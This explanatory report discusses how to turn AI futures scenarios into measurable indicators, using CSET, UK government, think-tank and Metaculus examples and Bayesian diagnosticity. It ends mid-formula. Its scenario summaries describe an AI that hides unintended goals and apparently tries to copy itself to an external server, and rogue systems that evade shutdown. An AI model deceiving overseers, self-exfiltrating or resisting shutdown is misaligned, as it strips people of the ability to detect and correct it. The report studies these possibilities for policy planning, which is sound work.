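# Measurable indicators for AI futures scenarios

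## Scenarios, forecasts and indicators

An AI scenario describes in words one way that artificial intelligence, and the economy and politics around it, might develop. Governments, research institutes and companies have to plan for a technology whose course nobody can reliably predict, so they usually publish scenarios in sets, often without giving probabilities. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, surveys the available tools, from novels to expert polls and role-play, and values them mainly for widening the range of futures that people consider. Measurable indicators are quantities and events, such as a trade figure, a test score or a new law, that people can later use to tell which scenario the world has come to resemble.

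Two publications from 2020 show how a scenario differs from a forecast. In *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today*, Aiken and Page (2020) imagined three states of the world five years on. Both worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In one scenario, Domestic & Securitized, the global economy has not recovered from a slump, the United States and China have almost completely separated their economies, private money for speculative AI projects has disappeared, and US defence funding has grown. Aiken and Page gave this scenario no probability. A few months later, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) published a forecast in *Future Indices*, in which a crowd of online forecasters expected US-China trade to total $505 billion in 2021.

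Anyone could calculate that forecast's error once the US Census Bureau had released its trade data for 2021. The scenario cannot be scored in the same way, because it combines a recession, a diplomatic rupture and a change in who pays for AI research into one story. That story can be no more probable than its least probable claim. It was written to help policymakers consider what they would do in such a world, not to predict that it would happen.

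That use requires indicators. The safest policies work in all three worlds, but Page and colleagues point out that such robustness involves trade-offs, so a government needs to know when one world is becoming more likely than the others. Without indicators, two officials could read Domestic & Securitized in 2023, follow the same news, and disagree about whether it was coming true, because the text sets no limit on how much trade may remain in a "nearly complete" decoupling.

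An indicator is also of little use without a scenario, because readers have no stated reason to care when it changes. US–China trade fell by 15 percent in 2019, to $560 billion. The fall fits Domestic & Securitized, but it fits a second CSET scenario equally well: Tense Economic-Security Balance, in which hostility grows while the AI industry booms. It counts only against the third, Virtually Integrated, in which relations improve and tech companies hire across borders.

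### The vocabulary

A *condition* is a claim in a scenario that must hold for the scenario to count as having come about. In Domestic & Securitized, one condition is that tensions between the United States and China have increased. An *indicator* is an observable quantity or event that provides evidence about whether a condition holds. The yearly value of US–China trade, for example, is an indicator of tensions. CSET uses "predictor" and "metric" for nearly the same two things. A CSET predictor, though, is an early sign that Aiken and Page expected to see within three to 18 months if the world was heading towards the scenario, so it appears before the scenario has fully come about.

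Analysts cannot directly observe tensions or most other conditions that matter, so many indicators are *proxies*, which measure something related instead. For example, analysts count AI publications because they cannot observe the quantity of AI research itself. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. One of CSET's four measures of US–China tension was the number of Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. Its construct validity is open to doubt because the count may depend more on relations between China and Japan than on anything the United States does.

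A *threshold* is the value at which people agree to treat a condition as met. With a threshold of $500 billion in yearly trade, the actual figure for 2019 would not have counted as decoupling, but the $491 billion that CSET's crowd expected for 2020 would have. (CSET scored how far each measure departed from its past trend and did not set a threshold.) A *resolution rule* specifies in advance who decides whether the condition was met, from which data and on what date. For the trade question, the rule might be to use the Census Bureau's total for 2021 as first published in 2022. The date matters because statistical offices revise their figures, so two people using different editions could reach opposite conclusions.

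*Leading indicators* move before the change that people want to detect, and *lagging indicators* move only after it. Orders for AI chips rise before new data centres open. Productivity statistics respond to a new technology only after firms have put it to work. Leading indicators give people more time to respond, but they can also raise false alarms, as when companies cancel chip orders.

### Oil companies, armies and environmental models

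Scenario planning is older than its use on AI. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes how the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, where Wack had run the business environment division, gave up planning by forecast. From 1965 Shell had planned six years ahead on the assumption that existing trends would continue. Wack argued that forecasts based on the assumption that tomorrow will look much like today are usually right, so managers come to trust them, but that they fail in the years of upheaval when a company needs them most.

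Wack's own first scenarios, developed at Shell's French company, were disappointing. He crossed two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's regime for oil, and the four resulting scenarios led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. It helped to separate the uncertain from the predetermined, by which he meant events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to unfold. He gave the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, which is a very good leading indicator of flooding downstream. The flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that.

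In all of Shell's 1971 scenarios, the ratio of Iran's oil reserves to its yearly production would drop steeply, and Wack's team concluded that Iran would stop expanding output and try to raise prices. Shell could use the ratio to anticipate a change, but because it fell in every scenario, it lacked what analysts call diagnosticity, the ability to tell scenarios apart. Wack also criticized scenarios that merely put numbers on a familiar unknown, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel. The same criticism applies to indicators, because a precise measure doesn't make up for a lack of thought in the scenario.

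Peter Schwartz brought the Shell technique to a wider business readership. The publisher's description of his book *The Art of the Long View* says that stories capture hopes, fears and beliefs that are missing from bottom-line numbers. Even so, the last of his eight steps, as summarized by the management-training site Mind Tools, is to choose a few leading indicators and signposts and monitor them, so that a company learns as early as possible which scenario is closest to what is actually happening. RANE's *Scenario Planning and Strategic Forecasting* (2015) likewise places early indicators in the second part of an eight-step process, after the five steps for deciding which scenarios to write.

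Intelligence services, by contrast, began using indicators to watch for a single feared event and had little interest in stories. Cynthia Grabo, an American analyst who wrote on strategic warning, discussed lists of the preparations an adversary would have to make before an attack. Analysts draw up these lists in advance and check them against incoming reports. Analysts have since extended the technique from single threats to sets of hypotheses. IrregularChat Wiki's *Indicators*, an unsigned practitioners' guide that relies on a 2015 text by Beebe and Pherson, tells analysts to brainstorm indicators for each scenario and then keep those that are observable, valid, reliable and stable.

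For the US Army, the research institute RAND started from the plan. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, argued that after the Cold War no single future was likely enough to plan around, whereas an organisation could at least find out what its existing plans took for granted. Their method has five steps:

1. Identify the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force a significant change of plan.
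2. Ask which of them could plausibly fail within the planning period.
3. Define signposts for the vulnerable ones.
4. Define shaping actions, which try to prevent or bring about the failure.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for the failure in case it comes anyway.

For Dewar and colleagues, a signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in an assumption's vulnerability. They considered it hard to find signposts that were unambiguous and that no opponent could fake. Their method differs considerably from Schwartz's procedure because every signpost has an owner whose plan is at stake and who has a response to consider. They conceded that nothing could prove in the short term that the method improves plans, and that even years of monitoring a plan would not prove it without a competing plan running alongside. Their evidence of success was that Army planners had found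 the method useful.

Environmental researchers added models to written scenarios. In the "story and simulation" method, which Joseph Alcamo described, writers draft narratives about subjects such as land use or water demand, and modellers use simulations to attach numbers to them. The numbers are derived from the story and the model's equations rather than observed, but later readers can compare them with measurements, which they could not do with a narrative alone.

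### The question reaches AI forecasting

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) presents a research agenda developed with the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 took part in the first round, where they named questions worth studying, and 12 went on to rate those questions from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

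Experts rated the question "What are the most useful indicators" 4.1 for importance and 3.89 for feasibility. They rated "What are the most probable AI development scenarios" 4.11 and 2.86. They considered the two questions equally important, but thought the first much more feasible to answer. Only eight or nine people rated each question, so the decimals mean little, but a full point is a large gap on a five-point scale. Gruetzemacher and colleagues sorted the questions into separate clusters. They came closest to connecting them when they suggested scenario exercises with doctoral students as a way to generate things to forecast.

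Gruetzemacher and colleagues also explain in their agenda why indicators for AI are hard to choose. Their model case is chess. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the best human player in 1997. They could do this because chess had one rating scale for people and programs, and the champion's rating marked the threshold. Most areas of AI have no such scale or threshold. For example, a language model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as developers add computing power, so it is easy to extrapolate, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues noted that nobody understood well what a given error implied for the tasks a model could do. Scores on tasks are easier to interpret but tend to move in jumps. Benchmarks, which are standard tests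 for AI systems, are also often poor proxies for how well a person handles complex work such as understanding language.

J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose team had won a US intelligence forecasting tournament, proposed connecting scenarios with forecasts by having forecasters answer clusters of small questions. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) reported their view that scenarios are too broad to be useful and forecasts too narrow. The questions in a cluster are chosen so that their answers together give an early sign of which scenario is likely to emerge. Any one question can be trivial, as long as its answer can be clearly determined.

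CSET tried a simplified version of this on Foretell, its crowd forecasting site, which had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students. Page and colleagues took the three 2025 scenarios, broke each into predictors, and found one or more metrics for every predictor they scored. They projected each metric forward from its own history, then showed that history to the crowd and asked for a forecast. The difference between forecast and projection is the "trend departure". To compare metrics that vary by different amounts, they divided it by the projection's 95 percent confidence interval:

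standardised departure = (crowd forecast − historical projection) ÷ size of the confidence interval

The crowd forecast $505 billion in trade for 2021, $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the interval of $156 billion gives a score of 0.9 in the direction of falling trade. In 2019, actual trade was $109 billion below the projection, but the interval was only $71 billion, so the fall scored 1.5. The score measures how surprising a change is, so a modest break in a steady series can score higher than a large swing in an erratic one.

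Page and colleagues then averaged the metrics under each predictor. The score for tension between the United States and China was 0.6, the average of trade (0.9), visas for Chinese visitors of exceptional ability (1.1), unfavourable American opinion of China (0.5) and the airspace incursions (0). Giving trade half of the total weight and the incursions a tenth would have raised the score to 0.8. The table compares the five predictor scores with the movement expected under each scenario.

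| Predictor | Crowd's departure from trend | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tensions | +0.6 | up | down | up |
| Defence Department AI research investment | +0.2 | up | down | up |
| Commercial AI research investment | +0.2 | down | up | up |
| Skilled-labour migration | −0.3 | down | up | not used |
| Remote tech economy | +5.2 | flat or down | up | not used |

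From these scores Page and colleagues concluded that Virtually Integrated was receding and that the other two scenarios were close. They chose not to average the predictors into one score per scenario because they thought this would magnify errors in the choice and weighting of measures. The table supports their concern. If each score is counted as positive where it matches a scenario and negative where it contradicts it, a plain average puts Virtually Integrated first at about 0.9, Tense Economic-Security Balance second at 0.3 and Domestic & Securitized last at −0.9. This reverses their conclusion because of one series, the number of remote jobs for software engineers in the first year of the pandemic. Without that series, the averages are 0.3 for Tense Economic-Security Balance, 0.2 for Domestic & Securitized and −0.2 for Virtually Integrated, which agrees with what they concluded by eye.

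Some parts of the scenarios were never scored. Aiken and Page listed eight predictors for Tense Economic-Security Balance, but three had no metric, only a request for suggestions: the public's interest in automation, the dispute over open research, and the dispute over skilled migration and supply chains. For the conflict between security and privacy, which reshapes American party politics in the narrative, their metric was a count of news articles. Trade and visas were easy to measure because governments already counted them.

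Page and colleagues described Foretell as a proof of concept and planned to compare its crowd's accuracy with that of subject experts. According to CSET, the project became part of a larger forecasting programme supporting US government policy in January 2022, three years before the date of the scenarios it was set up to track.

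## Turning a scenario narrative into observable conditions

CSET's scenarios came with lists of predictors. Someone who wants to track an ordinary scenario has only the story and must find the observable claims in it. The work has six steps:

1. Split the narrative into conditions that could each hold or fail on their own.
2. Name the variable behind each condition.
3. Pick a data source and a unit.
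4. Set a threshold and a date.
5. Write the resolution rule.
6. Mark the conditions for which nobody collects data.

It would be quicker to start from data that already exist, but then the conditions that nobody measures would never get onto the list.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* is a good text to practise on because its method is explicit and it gives no probabilities. The office published it in June 2026, after working with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as a shared starting point for planning across government. Chapter 4 recommends that officials ask how they would know whether events were moving towards one of the futures and what they would need to measure, but it does not then list any measures.

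The annexes offer only fragments of observable conditions. For the slowest trajectory, Annex A, which summarises how capable AI becomes, mentions tasks that would take an experienced person days, and for the middle one, tasks that would take a month or longer. In the fastest, AI pursues goals over any length of time and "hundreds" of new drugs appear. Another annex compares the pace of adoption with that of electrification, the internet and smartphones, and describes the share of firms using AI in phrases such as "a sizeable minority".

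### Six uncertainties and five scenarios

The scenarios differ along six critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are both important and hard to predict:

- **Capability:** how fast AI improves, and at which tasks it matches or exceeds people.
- **Distribution and model access:** how many companies and countries develop the best systems, what those systems cost, and how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keep up with closed ones.
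- **Security:** whether AI systems act as intended and stay under control, and how much harm malicious users do with them.
- **Adoption:** how widely people and firms use AI and how much autonomy they give it.
- **Labour displacement:** whether AI mainly assists workers or replaces them.
- **Global cooperation:** whether countries agree on standards for AI or fight over it.

Each uncertainty has an axis from 1 to 5, with a short description of each end. A capability score of 1 means AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with longer, open-ended ones, while a 5 means it outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities. A high score means a better outcome on the security axis but a worse one on the labour displacement axis.

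| Axis | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, AI progress slows, organisations give AI little autonomy and the economy changes little. Open Frontier has the same slowdown, but cheap open-weight models spread quickly and criminals exploit them. In Augmented Growth, AI reaches the level of an average remote worker while people stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but it displaces office workers on a mass scale and the profits flow abroad. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually everything, the United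 States and China race each other, and the leading system conceals goals of its own.

The scores are too imprecise to serve as thresholds. Because the axes have descriptions only at 1 and 5, a 3 means little more than "about halfway". Each description also combines several claims. A 1 on the distribution axis means that a few companies and countries monopolise development, closed models far outperform open ones, and high costs limit the public's access to the best systems. Transformation Economy gets a 1, although AI is affordable for most applications in its narrative. An analyst therefore has to track the number of leading developers, how far open models lag behind closed ones, and the price separately.

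### From 32 combinations to five

The Government Office for Science used *morphological analysis* to help choose its original five scenarios in 2023. In this method, analysts list the possible values of every variable, form all the combinations, and discard those that are internally inconsistent. According to the office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the team first grouped 27 sub-uncertainties into five critical uncertainties, then reduced each of the five to two extreme outcomes, which gives 32 combinations. The team called this unrealistically binary but needed it to keep the number of combinations manageable.

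Testing every outcome against every other eliminated combinations that were particularly implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. Experts then voted on which of these were diverse and interesting enough to develop, and chose five.

The first 19 combinations were dropped because they seemed implausible, but the other eight passed that test and were dropped by a vote. The future could still resemble one of those eight, and an observer who asks only which of the five scenarios fits best would then misclassify it. The office also expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or move from one to another. Both possibilities are reasons to record results for each condition separately.

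### One condition worked in full

The summary of Augmented Growth opens with the claim that by 2030 AI "can automate most tasks that a remote human worker could perform", driving scientific breakthroughs, transforming public services and creating an economic boom. That sentence contains four conditions and three causal claims. Growth figures could confirm the boom without showing that AI caused it, so the causal claims need separate entries on the list. The discussion below covers only the first condition.

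**The variable** is the share of remote workers' tasks that AI can do, but "most" could refer to the number of tasks or to the time they take. Suppose a remote bookkeeper has ten kinds of task, and AI can do six of them, which fill 12 hours of a 40-hour week. AI can do 60 percent of the job by count but only 30 percent by hours. Hours are the better measure because the scenario is about how much work AI could take over.

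"Can" refers to ability, so a survey of how many firms use AI would not measure it. Ability and use deliberately differ in Augmented Growth, where social, legal and practical considerations keep people involved in most tasks that AI could do. People in the narrative give AI systems high-level direction, so "automate" can fairly be read as allowing a person to set the task but not to repair the result.

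Finding a data source is the hardest step, because no statistical office publishes this share. The nearest existing proxy is the time horizon that the research organisation METR measures. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes about half the time. The Government Office for Science puts it at 12 hours as of February 2026. A working month is about 160 hours, so reaching the "month or longer" in Annex A would require roughly a thirteenfold increase. But the office warns that the measure does not directly capture broader, messier kinds of cognitive work. The scenario also assumes that errors are rare enough for people to trust AI, and a 50 percent success rate is far from that. The time horizon could therefore pass one month without the condition being met.

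A direct test of the scenario's claim would be expensive. It would use real remote jobs from many occupations, with a record of how long people took to complete each one.

The threshold is then more than half of the hours in the sample, and the date is 31 December 2030. "By 2030" could equally mean before 2030 begins. That one-year difference is large for a scenario published only four and a half years before the later date, so the choice has to be recorded.

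**The resolution rule** might read:

> The condition holds if, by 31 December 2030, a general-purpose AI system has completed jobs that make up more than half the working hours in a sample of 500 remote jobs, drawn in 2026 from at least 20 occupations. A job counts as completed if assessors judge that a client would accept the work, without knowing whether a person or an AI did it. A person may set the task but may not correct the result. If nobody has run the test by that date, the question is void.

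The sample has to date from 2026 because employers may stop paying people for tasks that AI does well. A sample drawn in 2030 would then consist largely of tasks AI still fails at, and the measured share could fall even as AI improved. The void clause stops people from treating a missing test as a negative result. The rule should also specify whether unreleased systems count. In Take-Off, the public has access only to systems about six months behind the best ones, so testing only public systems would detect the change late.

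For economic conditions, the rule must also specify in advance which government interventions would void the question. The office deliberately left UK government intervention out of its scenarios so that officials could test policies against them. If ministers responded to Transformation Economy by subsidising employment, and unemployment stayed stable as a result, that would not show that the scenario had misjudged AI.

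Some organisations rely on continuing expert judgement instead of fixed rules. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) weighs three projections of AI progress over 36 months. The institute finds relevant news with AI-based methods, and its experts review the results. Expert review can account for developments that the writers of a fixed rule did not foresee. It is also easier to bias, because the reviewers decide what a piece of news means after seeing it.

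**Conditions without data** come last. "Transformed" public services could mean shorter waiting times, better health or merely new software, and the result would depend on which meaning was chosen. The problem is deeper in Take-Off, where the leading AI system acquired goals during training that its developers never intended, and hides them. Incidents look isolated, repairs seem to work, and nobody can verify the system's internal reasoning. The usual security indicators, such as counts of serious incidents, would look much the same as in a safe world. The narrative's only hint of the problem is a leaked memo suggesting that the system tried to copy itself to an external server. The entry for this condition should be "no indicator", because a proxy that gave false reassurance would be worse than having none.

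### Scenarios with the same capabilities

The remote-worker condition does not distinguish Augmented Growth from Transformation Economy. Both narratives describe it in the same words and have a capability score of 3. Their dates differ slightly, "by 2030" in one and "from 2029 onwards" in the other, but a system that arrived in 2029 would satisfy both. No other capability indicator can distinguish them either, however accurate it is, because the two futures differ in what people, companies and governments do with equally good systems.

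| Observable | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|
| UK unemployment | stable | at recession-era levels |
| Displaced workers | many new roles emerge | only half find new work |
| UK economic growth | back to early-2000s rates | reduced |
| Developers of the leading systems | several US companies | two US companies |
| Open-weight models | have partly closed the gap | about 18 months behind |
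| Firms using AI | around half | the majority |
| Safety standards | shared among allies, with gaps in compliance | none mentioned |

The lag between open-weight and closed models distinguishes the scenarios particularly clearly. The Government Office for Science cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models currently match closed ones after about three months. The lag falls below three months in Augmented Growth and rises to 18 months in Transformation Economy. Unemployment also distinguishes the two scenarios, provided that "recession-era" is defined by reference to a specific recession. The share of firms using AI is nearly useless for telling them apart, because "around half" and "the majority" could mean 49 and 51 percent.

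The scores differ most on cooperation, 5 against 1. The low end of that axis describes rivalry, conflict and disrupted supply chains, but the cooperation section of Transformation Economy is mostly about Britain's dependence on foreign technology and its weak position in trade negotiations. An analyst should take the condition from the narrative, which contains the scenario's claims, and so measure import dependence rather than count conflicts and supply disruptions as the axis would suggest. Measuring cooperation itself raises enough problems that it is discussed separately later.

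Slow Burn and Open Frontier are a second such pair, with nearly identical descriptions of what AI can do. In both, progress slows only after 2028, so rapid progress in 2026 and 2027 would not by itself count against either. Both also include a market correction in 2028, so a crash in AI shares would fit both equally well.

The slowdown in Slow Burn comes from limits of computing power, current designs and specialised data, while in Open Frontier it comes from geopolitical conflict that disrupts chip supplies. The scenarios also differ by two points on each of the distribution, security, adoption and displacement axes. In Open Frontier, Chinese systems are the default outside the United States and Europe, rogue AI systems evade shutdown, and there are significant layoffs in technology, finance and professional services. In Slow Burn, a public backlash deters organisations from using AI, and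 job losses are mainly among the most junior staff.

Official surveys already measure AI adoption, but without a question about depth of use, the current figure fits both Slow Burn and Open Frontier. About one in four UK firms used AI in 2026, according to figures that the office cites. The scenarios describe integration, which is a narrower condition than use. In Slow Burn, "only a small proportion" of firms have successfully integrated AI, while in Open Frontier a sizeable minority have integrated it into their workflows. A firm where two employees use a chatbot would count in the survey but probably in neither scenario.

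### Scores on a moving baseline

The meaning of the scores can also change over time. In the 2026 edition, 1 and 5 mark the ends of the range that the office considered plausible for 2030, given the state of AI in 2026. Even a 1 on capability means systems substantially more capable than today's, and even a 1 on adoption means widespread use. A 5 on security still allows for some malicious use.

In its 2023 scenarios, the Government Office for Science described the low end of the capability axis as gradual improvement, with systems limited to "call and response" under human oversight. By June 2026, it wrote that AI systems already operate with high autonomy. The office needed a new low end because current systems had surpassed the old one.

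Open Frontier replaced a scenario called AI Wild West, and its capability score dropped from 3 to 1. According to Annex C, which lists the changes between editions, the scenario now represents a slowdown rather than a continuation. That slowdown starts from a much higher level, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that the office now imagines weaker AI.

The office also lowered Slow Burn from 2 to 1 on adoption because it wanted the scenario to show the lowest plausible level. Transformation Economy rose from 3 to 5 on adoption because the labour displacement it describes would require many more firms to adopt AI. Take-Off fell from 4 to 1 on safety after absorbing another scenario about unpredictable systems. It also fell from 2 to 1 on cooperation. The office added a new scenario, Augmented Growth, and gave labour displacement, previously part of adoption, its own axis. None of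 these changes came from measuring the world, so a chart of the scores over time would mostly record editorial decisions.

Even the current scores are in some doubt, since Slow Burn has a 2 for access in Annex C but a 3 in the scenario's heading. An absolute threshold such as "half of UK firms" avoids these problems because it means the same in every edition.

Users also change the axes. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning, it assumed high capability and redefined access as the health and care system's ability to deploy AI at scale. That definition makes sense for a health department, but it needs different indicators from the original.

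### Thresholds before stories

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, worked in the opposite order and wrote its thresholds before its narratives. Its team began with 25 parameters that could change important decisions about AI and kept nine that were as causally independent of each other as possible. Each parameter is either true or false:

| Parameter | Counts as true if |
|---|---|
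| Economically useful agents | AI reliably does well-defined tasks of more than five steps, common in low-to-average paying jobs, and roughly equals people on tests of such work |
| Automated AI research | AI can speed up all AI research and development at least threefold |
| Guardrails against misuse | safeguards prevent misuse that kills over 1 million people, costs over $100 billion or shifts an election by over 3 percent |
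| Scalable alignment | a known method makes AI share its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work |
| Narrow US lead | the best US developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | one developer is at least a year ahead of all others |
| Powerful open-weight models | a model trained with over 10²⁷ operations is public |
| US–China AI rivalry | both governments launch big projects, such as investments above $10 billion, to win a decisive advantage |
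| Multilateral safety agreement | at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, EU and China, adopt binding limits on AI development |

The rule of causal independence helps in building scenarios but makes them harder to track, because it excludes consequences, which are often what governments measure best. The team set job loss aside as a mere consequence of more autonomous AI, although job loss already had a usable threshold, a five-percentage-point rise in US unemployment caused by AI.

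Nine true-or-false parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team examined pairs and triplets of values and discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Ruling out one pair removes a quarter of all combinations, or 128. For example, the team ruled out an arms race without automated AI research because it judged that governments would not treat AI as urgent enough. It grouped the remaining combinations into about ten typical futures, which some 20 outside experts helped refine.

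The team also left out worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. It considered them plausible but less relevant to policy. If such a world came about, all the parameters would be observable, but no scenario would match it.

Readers can check the reasoning because the thresholds are in writing. The Centre for Future Generations also discards the combination of a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead without any international agreement. Its explanation describes the narrow lead as *at least* one year, although it had defined a narrow lead as less than one year. Under that definition the combination is possible, for example if the front-runner is Chinese. Readers could not have spotted this error if the parameter had been vaguer, such as "close competition".

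The parameters have no resolution rule. The team named no one to judge whether AI could triple the speed of research, and the definition allows for a capability that developers never use. As a proxy, the team chose RE-Bench, a METR test with seven machine-learning research tasks, on which a strong reference solution scores 1. It took 0.75 as the best result for 2024 and projected a path of scores for each scenario, as illustrations rather than predictions. It expected scores to reach a practical ceiling at about 1.7, so in the fastest scenario the projected scores are identical from 2029 in an ending where AI brings a "Cognitive Revolution" and in one where people lose control of it.

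*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios: The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. A chart places them by the speed of AI progress and the concentration of AI development, two dimensions that the paper describes as "not precisely defined". The narratives are easier to check because they proceed year by year. In The Plateau, for example, accountants rely daily on AI agents by late 2025, and the largest public models of mid-2026 use well over 10²⁷ operations in training.

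In the scenario, a fictional company called FrontierAI starts a training run in early 2027 that is five times larger than any used for a public model. In one ending, the result disappoints and AI share prices collapse. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a comparable open-weight model, and by December 2027 outsiders have removed that model's safeguards. The two endings share the same events until FrontierAI's run is complete, so no indicator can distinguish them before then.

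### From indicators to forecasting questions

In spring 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which had just organised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, held a two-day workshop on four scenarios they had prepared for 2030. In *The Pause Perdures*, society has halted AI at about the level of GPT-5, then a future model. In *Gatekeeper*, a single superintelligent system under shared global governance prevents rivals from emerging. In *Accelerando, Diminuendo*, people gradually hand decisions to AI until the human population is falling and few understand why. In *Crash on Takeoff*, an AI that a company has secretly helped to improve itself drives humanity to extinction.

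Experts named developments that would push the world towards each scenario and ranked them by importance. For the top twenty or so, the organisers identified relevant government policies and agreements between AI companies, and turned these into questions to be answered with probabilities. Most were conditional questions about how likely a policy was if some event happened first, or how likely a later outcome was with and without the policy.

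In one question, participants forecast whether AI agents would improve the software around their own language model. They put the chance at 90 percent without restrictions on how programs may call such models, and at 67 percent with restrictions. They gave the restrictions only a 7 percent chance of becoming policy by 2027. Adoption of the policy can serve as an indicator because it would lower the forecast for self-improvement by 23 points. The policy might not cause the whole drop, since a government willing to impose such rules would probably be doing other things to slow AI too.

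About 20 people took part in the forecasting, but only five or six on average answered each question, and Metaculus itself rated the resilience of the results as low to moderate. It published median forecasts for policies and events but no probability for any of the four scenarios, so relating the forecasts to the scenarios still required judgement.

The workshop also showed that a condition can be easy to resolve but reveal little about severity. Participants gave an 80 percent chance to a "moderate AI catastrophe" by 2030 and 2 percent to one that kills more than a tenth of humanity. They thought a moderate catastrophe would raise the chance of US limits on computing power for AI training by 2025 from 10 to 30 percent. Any disaster, or series of disasters within 30 days, counted as a moderate catastrophe if it led a head of state or another senior official from a permanent member of the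 UN Security Council to express concern publicly. News reports would make that easy to check, but a statement from one foreign minister would be enough, so the 80 percent estimate doesn't show how much damage the participants expected.

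## Choosing indicators that tell scenarios apart

An indicator separates scenarios only if it is more probable in one than in another, however clear its resolution rule. For example, a crash in AI shares in 2028 would be easy to confirm, but it would fit both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, two of the UK government's scenarios, and so would do little to tell them apart. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives a measure of how well an indicator separates scenarios, known as its diagnosticity.

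### Updating the odds

For any two scenarios, the rule is a multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of the first scenario divided by the probability of the second, before the evidence arrives. The posterior odds are the same ratio after it arrives. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence in the first scenario divided by its probability in the second.

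In an invented example, an analyst assigns probabilities of 30, 50 and 20 percent to slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. (An expert panel whose forecasts come up later uses the same three names, but these numbers are not the panel's.) Her indicator is whether an AI system will complete most of a set of month-long software projects by the end of 2028. She puts the chance of this at 5 percent if progress is slow, 30 percent if moderate and 80 percent if rapid.

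Suppose a system succeeds. The prior odds of rapid against slow progress were 20 to 30, or 0.67, and the likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 5 = 16. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 10.7, so rapid progress is now more than ten times as likely as slow progress. To get probabilities for all three scenarios, the analyst multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.015, 0.15 and 0.16. The analyst then divides each product by their sum, 0.325.

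| Invented example | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance that a system completes the projects | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| Probability if one does | 5% | 46% | 49% |
| Probability if none does | 42% | 52% | 6% |
| Chance that spending on computing power rises | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| Probability if it rises | 28% | 50% | 21% |

The analyst's other indicator is whether AI companies will spend more on computing power in 2028 than in 2027. She expects this in every scenario, so the likelihood ratio of rapid to slow progress is only 1.1, and an increase in spending would raise the probability of rapid progress by only one point. No increase would be more informative, because it would halve that probability to about 10 percent. Analysts who record only events that happen miss this kind of evidence.

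An indicator can also separate some pairs of scenarios better than others. The software projects favour rapid over slow progress by 16 to 1, but rapid over moderate progress by only 2.7 to 1. A good list therefore needs at least one indicator that clearly separates each pair, including pairs such as Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy that no capability test can separate.

### Indicators that overlap

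Suppose a second laboratory builds its own set of month-long projects, the analyst again assigns success probabilities of 5, 30 and 80 percent, and an AI system again succeeds. If she multiplies the likelihoods as though the tests were independent, the probability of rapid progress rises to 74 percent and that of slow progress falls below 1 percent. But if the two sets are so alike that any system that passes one also passes the other, the second result adds no information, and the probability of rapid progress should stay at 49 percent.

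Most real cases lie in between. The correct calculation for two results, A and B, is:

P(A and B | scenario) = P(A | scenario) × P(B | A, scenario)

The last term is the probability of the second result in that scenario, given that the first has happened. If the analyst puts it at 70, 80 and 95 percent for the three scenarios, the probability of rapid progress rises only from 49 to 54 percent.

Indicators need to be independent of each other only within each scenario. Two indicators may rise together because rapid progress causes both, and each is then separate evidence of rapid progress. Counting both is double counting when they share some other cause, such as the same test design, data source or company announcement.

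People can also disagree about whether two questions overlap. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) gives the example of someone who thinks in terms of "institutional competence" and so treats questions about two different crises as nearly the same. Someone who judges a government's effectiveness separately in each crisis would need both answers.

### Value of information

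A likelihood ratio describes how much an outcome would change the odds. Someone choosing what to monitor also needs to know how likely each outcome is, because watching for a decisive event usually reveals little if the event almost certainly won't happen. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute combined the two in a measure of the value of information.

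Their measure needs an ultimate question, U, and an indicator event, c. In their study, U was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The value of information is the expected change in a person's belief about U on learning whether c happened:

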